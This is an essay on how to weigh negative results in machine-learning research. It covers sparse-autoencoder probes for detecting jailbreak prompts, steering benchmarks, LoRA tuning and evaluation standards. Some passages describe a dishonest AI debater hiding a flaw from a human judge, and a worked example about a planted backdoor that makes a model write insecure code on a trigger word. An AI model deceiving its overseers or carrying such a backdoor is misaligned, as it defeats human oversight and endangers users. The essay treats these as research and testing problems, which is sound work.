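The list of numbers that represents a token inside a language model is hard to interpret because each number responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns this list, perhaps a few thousand numbers long, into a much longer one and then reconstructs the original from it. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and nonzero entries in the longer list. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 has about 131,000 entries, of which only about ten are active, or nonzero, at a time. Researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, stands for one concept, such as baseball.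 If so, they could read the model's concepts from the active features and steer the model by increasing a feature's value.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore tested whether the tool helped with a practical task, detecting users' harmful intentions. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Their baseline was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the model's original list by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected a detector that used only a few features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

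Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. It scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

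Smith and colleagues describe the drop on new prompts as distinct in their summary, but say elsewhere that only a small gap generally remained with five or more features. They also based their decision on known flaws in the features and negative results from other teams. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the tool on several tasks where it had looked promising.

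### The comparison on steering

A result from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also influenced the team. The paper tested ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A separate test measured how well the methods detected whether a text contained the concept.

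| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference between average signals with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with a matching published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

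The last two rows show that much of the failure at detection came from choosing the wrong feature. A language model wrote the published labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. But choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, then found a better way to choose features for steering. They took features that were active on forum posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", kept those that also had a direct effect on the model's output, and used the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

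Part of this gain probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The selection helped too, because the selected features beat randomly chosen ones when both kept their published labels. Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the choice of strength cannot explain the improvement. The new result shows that some features steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

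### Was it the right test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's choice of task, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by excluding ones irrelevant to the task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people want to detect harmful intent, and that a tool is less valuable if it does this worse than a simple probe. DeepMind's experiment is good evidence about how useful the features are for that task, but weak evidence about whether they match the model's concepts.

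Later work supports both sides. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the negative results concern acting on concepts people already have in mind, and that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unexpected ones.

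DeepMind's team made such a discovery in its own project. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and this led the team to find that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods too, so claims about discovery also need a comparison with those methods.

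The DeepMind team moved on to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. The team said it was not giving up on autoencoders for good and that others should still work on the autoencoders' flaws. Minsky and Papert had also qualified their judgement about multilayer networks, presenting it as a guess, but later writers dropped the qualification.

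### A problem that set the next goal

A negative result can also give researchers a specific problem to solve. In AI safety by *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that each system will point out the other's mistakes, so that the person can judge debates about questions they couldn't answer alone.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way debate can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding the false step would mean locating a factor,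 and no fast method for that is known. The judge cannot rely on a debater's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a way around this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats on a smaller claim until a person can judge it. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it does not have to find the error.

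For example, suppose that one of 100 steps is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can give every step a 99% probability of being true, and the prover cannot gain from a challenge. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

By the same arithmetic, a valid argument with 100 steps would also fail if the estimator set the probability that each step is correct slightly too low. The protocol's guarantee therefore needs a *stability* assumption, that the conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. If the assumption fails, the protocol still discourages dishonest arguments, but an honest prover may be unable to get a true claim accepted. The proof also concerns which strategies earn the most reward, and does not show that training would find them. Still, researchers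 learned from the 2020 problem what a better protocol had to achieve, and the 2025 proof gives them a next question to investigate, namely which useful arguments are stable.

### Why researchers make negative claims

Bowman's critique of understated claims suggests that many researchers were trying to correct hype. Exaggerated reports about language systems were common, and describing the systems' failures must have seemed a responsible way to respond.

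A reader of Bowman's draft doubted that a wish to counter hype explained most of the examples. Understatement is also common in fields with no hype to correct. Several of the papers Bowman criticised, including the one by Jang and Lukasiewicz, cited old failures just before presenting a new method meant to fix them. A researcher who wanted to lower expectations would be unlikely to announce a solution in the same paper. In other cases, the writers may have copied an outdated description from an earlier paper. Bowman largely agreed, and said that the explanation based on hype was too charitable to some researchers.

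Another reader gave an example of a new method benefiting from a weak comparison. Delphi's developers reported that their model, which was trained to make ethical judgements, scored 91% on their test, against 52% for GPT-3, which was about chance. With better prompts and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%, which reduced Delphi's lead from 39 percentage points to about 7.

Researchers may also understate results out of caution, because a reviewer is more likely to attack a claim that a system understands language than a claim that it does not.

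Competition for money was an open motive in the perceptron dispute. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind his and Minsky's research, partly because they thought neural network research was wasting funds. This is a reason to examine their unproved judgement closely, but it doesn't affect whether their theorems are correct.

Incentives can also discourage negative results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that surprisingly few negative results had appeared about practical uses of sparse autoencoders, while the positive studies each examined a single example and varied in how carefully they tested alternatives. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team describes repeatedly finding an apparent advantage for the autoencoders that disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline. The team had wanted the autoencoders to succeed,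 so it is less likely to have neglected them to get a negative result, although it could still have chosen unsuitable tasks.

### What would have happened otherwise?

It is very hard to measure how much research a negative claim prevents. Grossberg wrote in 1989 that everyone who had worked on neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s could attest to the dampening effect of Minsky and Papert's hostility. But Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's early funding, doubted that more money would have achieved much with the hardware of the time. He told Olazaran, "I'm not quite sure what would have been done with it".

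Comparing countries does not settle how much the book affected research. European researchers could read it too, and more of them kept working on neural networks, which suggests that local funding and institutions also mattered. But the Europeans were often studying the brain, so they had less reason to care whether perceptrons were a good route to AI.

Nobody can say how much each result contributed, even for sparse autoencoders, where the DeepMind team explained its decision. Several negative results appeared within about three months, and the team was already worried about the tool's flaws. A later fall in the number of papers could be due to those results, better alternatives or a change in fashion.

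A negative result's influence is easier to trace when it leads to new work than when it stops work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name the problem they set out to solve, and the researchers who proved the disentanglement theorem went on to study what a few labels could add. Projects that people abandon or never start rarely leave such a record. Funders could create one by asking teams to write down their plans before an important result is due and again afterwards. This would show which plans changed, but not whether the abandoned ones would have succeeded.

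## What should a negative result show before it is believed?

A negative result can end a line of research, so the quality of its evidence matters. Researchers in several fields have proposed standards for this evidence, most of which apply to experiments.

### Who has proposed standards

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for testing defences against altered pictures. The claim that a defence works is a negative claim, usually supported by a series of failed attacks. Many items on the checklist help a team tell whether the attacks failed because the defence is good or because they were applied badly. Carlini and colleagues dated the list 18 February 2019 because they expected the common mistakes to change. They also warned that a useless defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences did not pass them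 all.

Other teams have used the list. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes item-by-item answers to it, some only two words long. A completed checklist shows which steps a team took, but readers still have to judge how well the team carried them out.

Bowman proposed a shorter rule that anyone describing a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He limited the rule to failures because developers usually repeat a success on the next generation of models, but few people repeat a failure.

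In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ask political and social scientists who use language models in their research to report the model, all its settings, how they accessed it, the full prompt and the date of the test. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) considers which failures journals should publish.

### Theorems

These proposals barely address theorems. A reader of an impossibility theorem needs to know what it assumes, whether real networks satisfy those assumptions, and how large a failure it predicts.

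Theorists usually state their assumptions but less often test them, although some are easy to test. For example, Yotam Wolf's theorem about rare bad behaviours implies that each additional sentence of suitable text should raise the odds of bad behaviour by a similar factor. A team could measure this in a real model. If the odds levelled off, the theorem would not describe that model.

Whether a theorem matters in practice depends on how large a failure it predicts. The diagonal argument about hallucination gives no error rate, but the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data does.

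Proofs that a defence works need the same scrutiny. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only a particular set of pictures. They still prefer a proof to a set of failed attacks, but in 2019 the best defences without proofs appeared to withstand far larger changes to a picture than defences with proofs did.

Even a sound argument can mislead people who only read about it, as Bender and Koller's argument about meaning did. Anyone who publishes a theorem could make this less likely by listing similar but stronger claims that the theorem does not support.

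### Tests that can detect success

A *positive control* is a case in which the method should succeed. Researchers include one to check that their test can detect a success. For attacks on image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues suggest several:

- Attack a similar network that has no defence.
- Attack a defence that others have already broken.
- Build a network with a deliberate weakness and attack that.
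- Allow much larger changes to the pictures. If an attack may turn every picture plain grey, no classifier can do better than guess, so an attack that still fails must contain a mistake.

The same idea works for *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show an ability it may have. A team could train a copy of the model to hide an ability it is known to have, then check whether the team's prompts and fine-tuning bring it back. If these methods fail, then failing to find some other ability with them is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

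The test items must also be solvable. Bowman points out that a test made up only of a model's errors may contain many questions on which people reasonably disagree, so even a careful person could score 0%. Researchers can check this by having a person or a program complete every item under the same scoring rules. This check would have exposed the impossible river crossings in Apple's puzzle test.

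If the control works and the items are solvable, the failure still has several possible causes. Argyle and colleagues describe four, each of which calls for a different response:

| Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|
| The prompt is poor | Other prompts |
| Safety training makes the model refuse or distort its answer | A model with different safety training, or fine-tuning |
| This particular model is too weak | Larger models and other model families |
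| No language model can do the task | A different tool, at least until better models exist |

They warn against *overinterpretation*, which means treating a bad prompt or a weak model as evidence about all language models. Overinterpretation is hard to avoid. In April 2025, they themselves listed complex reasoning among the tasks that might be beyond language models. DeepSeek's proof-writing model appeared later that year, with results on Olympiad problems. Giving the date of the original claim lets readers see that it may be out of date.

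The number of trials matters too. After *n* failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, and comparisons between two methods need repeated training runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method missed three out of four real improvements and reported a false one about one time in ten. Suppose a researcher thinks a new method has a 50% chance of being better, and a single run of each method shows no improvement. By Bayes's rule, the researcher should lower that estimate only to about 45%.

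### How tuning changed a result about LoRA

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A typical grid of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, one with *r* columns and the other with *r* rows. If *r*, called the *rank*, is 16, developers train only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. They also choose a number α, and LoRA multiplies the addition by α/*r*.

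*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on code and mathematics and searched thoroughly for the best learning rate for each method. The first version, from May 2024, concluded that LoRA did substantially worse "in most settings".

But for some of the training on code they had kept α at 32, even at rank 256, so the program multiplied LoRA's addition by only one eighth. Two readers pointed out that α should be larger at high ranks. The revised version of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* uses twice the rank, or 512, which makes the multiplier 2. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that the best models solved:

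| Training data | LoRA, first version | LoRA, revised version | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions with answers | 40.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 20 billion tokens of code | 17.5 | 22.4 | 26.3 |

LoRA fully caught up on the questions with answers but still fell short on the much larger body of code. The revised paper limits its main negative claim to LoRA's "standard low-rank settings". In a separate test, α = 512 did much better than α = 32 at every learning rate, so a thorough search over learning rates alone had not revealed the effect of α.

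Thinking Machines, an AI company that wants to make fine-tuning widely available, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). It tried many learning rates in each experiment, with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it was applied to every layer and had enough trainable parameters to store what the data contained.

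The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to 14 models put the ratio at 9.8, and preliminary evidence suggested about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* notes that people often keep the old learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. They then train at about a tenth of LoRA's best rate and may wrongly conclude that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning.

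LoRA still did worse in three situations:

- The dataset contained more information than the added numbers could store.
- Each training step used a large batch of examples. A higher rank did not fix this.
- LoRA applied only to the attention layers, even with as many trainable numbers as a version applied to other layers.

Rank-1 LoRA was enough for reinforcement learning on maths problems. Thinking Machines argues that each attempt supplies at most about one bit of information, because the only feedback is whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million trainable numbers.

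The learning rate does not explain Biderman and colleagues' first result, since their best rates for LoRA were already 10 to 20 times higher on the questions with answers. A larger α cannot be essential everywhere either, because Thinking Machines kept it at 32. The two teams used different models and measures of success. Thinking Machines mostly measured how well the models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues tested whether the programs their models wrote worked. Both teams found that LoRA falls behind when the dataset is very large.

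Even the tenfold rule does not guarantee a fair comparison. Alderete and colleagues followed it when they trained a model with 400 million weights to recognise unsafe prompts. With 15 runs per method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then searched on separate data and found that the best learning rate for each method was a quarter of the one they had used. The ratio of ten was right, but both rates were too high, which mainly hurt LoRA. At the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%.

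Their study is also a good example of how to test a claim of "no difference". Before the first run, they decided that a gap of less than two percentage points would count as unimportant. At the original rates, the 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the test was inconclusive. At the better rates, it ran from −0.75 to 0, well inside the limit. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence, because a small or noisy test can miss a large difference.

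Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues had picked LoRA's learning rate using the test questions. The apparent gain was 1.0 to 1.3 points, but choosing the rate that happened to score highest could have produced about 1.0 points by itself, so they moved the search to separate data.

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, but *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that they perform about as well as plain LoRA once each has a suitable learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* found that the best rate can also change with LoRA's rank, which determines how many parameters it adds, so a rate copied from a paper that used a different rank may be wrong.

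Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning also depends on what is measured. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models trained with LoRA generally forget less of their earlier training than fully fine-tuned models, even when both learn the new task equally well. At high learning rates, though, the LoRA models sometimes forget more.

### How much effort is enough?

No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability, but a team still needs a reason to stop trying. Otherwise, researchers may keep rewriting prompts for a task that the model will never do, a danger that Argyle and colleagues describe as *underinterpretation*.

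One reason to believe a negative result is that more effort no longer helps. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps does not improve it. This check is easy to run but can be wrong. In the exclusive-or experiment whose loss stayed flat for tens of thousands of passes, going from 20,000 to 40,000 passes would have changed almost nothing, yet the network later learned the task.

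A second reason to believe a negative result is that the method received as much effort as its rival. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and one for the alternative, the comparison mostly reflects the difference in tuning. Equal effort supports a claim about which method is better, but not a claim that the worse one cannot work.

If someone may be trying to cause a failure, testers should search for one almost as hard as that person would, since random tests can easily miss a rare failure that a determined attacker would find.

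Readers can judge a team's effort only if the team describes it. Tramèr and colleagues reported their attacks on thirteen defences in the order they tried them, including their first guesses about each weakness. Reporting that two experts searched for 400 hours without finding a successful attack is more useful than saying the defence is secure, because readers can compare 400 hours with the time a real attacker might put in.

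### Publishing failures

Different teams' efforts add up only if they publish their failures, and most do not. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the results that showed no effect. Another study, of 82 articles on machine learning for equations of fluid flow, found that the new method beat the standard ones in 93% of the articles, but 79% of those comparisons used a weak version of the standard method.

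The best evidence that publishing rules can change how often papers report positive results comes from psychology. In a *Registered Report*, a journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee reports that 44% of 71 such papers had positive results, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

One edition of the machine learning workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better dealt with failures of large general-purpose models. Other researchers use the workshop's papers. Biderman and colleagues, for example, cite one on how fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied. But nobody seems to have measured whether the workshop stops people from repeating failed projects or changes what they believe.

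Lee divides failures into three types: those caused by a flawed method, those in which a sound experiment found no effect, and those in which nobody can tell which happened. The second type is almost always worth publishing. A flawed method is worth reporting only if others are likely to make the same mistake. Lee argues that such reports are more valuable now because language models can search thousands of them, but has not tested this. Lee also warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

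### When a warning is urgent

Meeting strict standards takes time and money. Alderete and colleagues needed 120 training runs to settle a two-point difference in one small model: 30 for the first comparison, 60 for the search and 30 for the second comparison. Few teams could train a model a thousand times larger that many times. Even repeating other people's work is slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that tested the 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

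A team can often publish a safety warning before doing all this, because one confirmed case is enough to show that a safety method sometimes fails. It can report that case at once, with the date and a list of what it has not tried, and leave for later any claim that the method usually fails or never works.

People can also act on a possibility they do not yet believe. Suppose that releasing a model with a working backdoor would do 50 times as much harm as delaying the release for a month, and that a month is enough to fix the problem. The delay is then worthwhile if the estimated chance of a backdoor is above 2%. A result too weak to support a general claim could still raise the estimate above 2%.

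The harm from believing a mistaken negative claim also depends on the claim. Developers who wrongly believe that a safety method does not work may abandon something useful or waste effort on alternatives. They may release a dangerous model if they wrongly believe that it cannot help build a weapon. Claims that would lead people to drop a precaution therefore need the strictest tests.

Bowman argues that people who run a system and see that it works well will stop trusting researchers who exaggerate its flaws by calling it useless. They may then ignore those researchers' correct warnings that the system does harm.

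### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a team announces that fine-tuning a model on 5,000 harmless answers cannot remove a planted habit of writing insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain word. The team tried the fine-tuning once, on one model, which then still wrote insecure code for all 20 prompts that contained the word.

B appeared on all twenty prompts, so we can be 95% confident that it still appears on at least 86% of such prompts in that model. This is good evidence that this one training run failed, but weak evidence about M, because the team tried only one learning rate, and the learning rate can determine whether a planted behaviour survives.

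The team now runs a larger test and decides in advance that M succeeds if B appears on fewer than 5% of prompts that contain the trigger word and the model's scores on general tests fall by no more than two points.

| | First test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 8 billion weights | Four from two families, with 1, 8, 8 and 70 billion weights |
| Learning rates | One | Five |
| Training runs | 1 | 60 (three at each rate for each model) |
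| Prompts with the word, per run | 20 | 300 |
| Positive control | None | M removes a weaker version of B, planted with fewer examples |
| Successful runs | 0 | 3 of 15 on the smallest model, 0 of 45 on the others |

The control shows that the team applied M properly and that its test can detect a success. But three failures at one learning rate are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at that rate. The team therefore chooses one of the 8-billion-weight models and the rate that weakened B most, and trains it 29 more times. All 29 runs fail, which puts the success rate there below 10%. The team can now write:

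> In tests in November 2026, fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless answers did not reliably remove this planted behaviour. It failed in all 74 runs on three models with 8 to 70 billion weights, and succeeded in 3 of 15 runs on a model with 1 billion weights. We estimate a success rate below 10% for one 8-billion-weight model at the most effective of five learning rates. We did not test longer training, other data or other planted behaviours.

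This version is longer, but another team would know what to try next and which result would contradict it. Justifying "cannot" would require a reason why M must fail. The trigger word doesn't appear in the harmless answers, which explains why M can fail to remove B, but the three successes on the smallest model show that M sometimes removes it.
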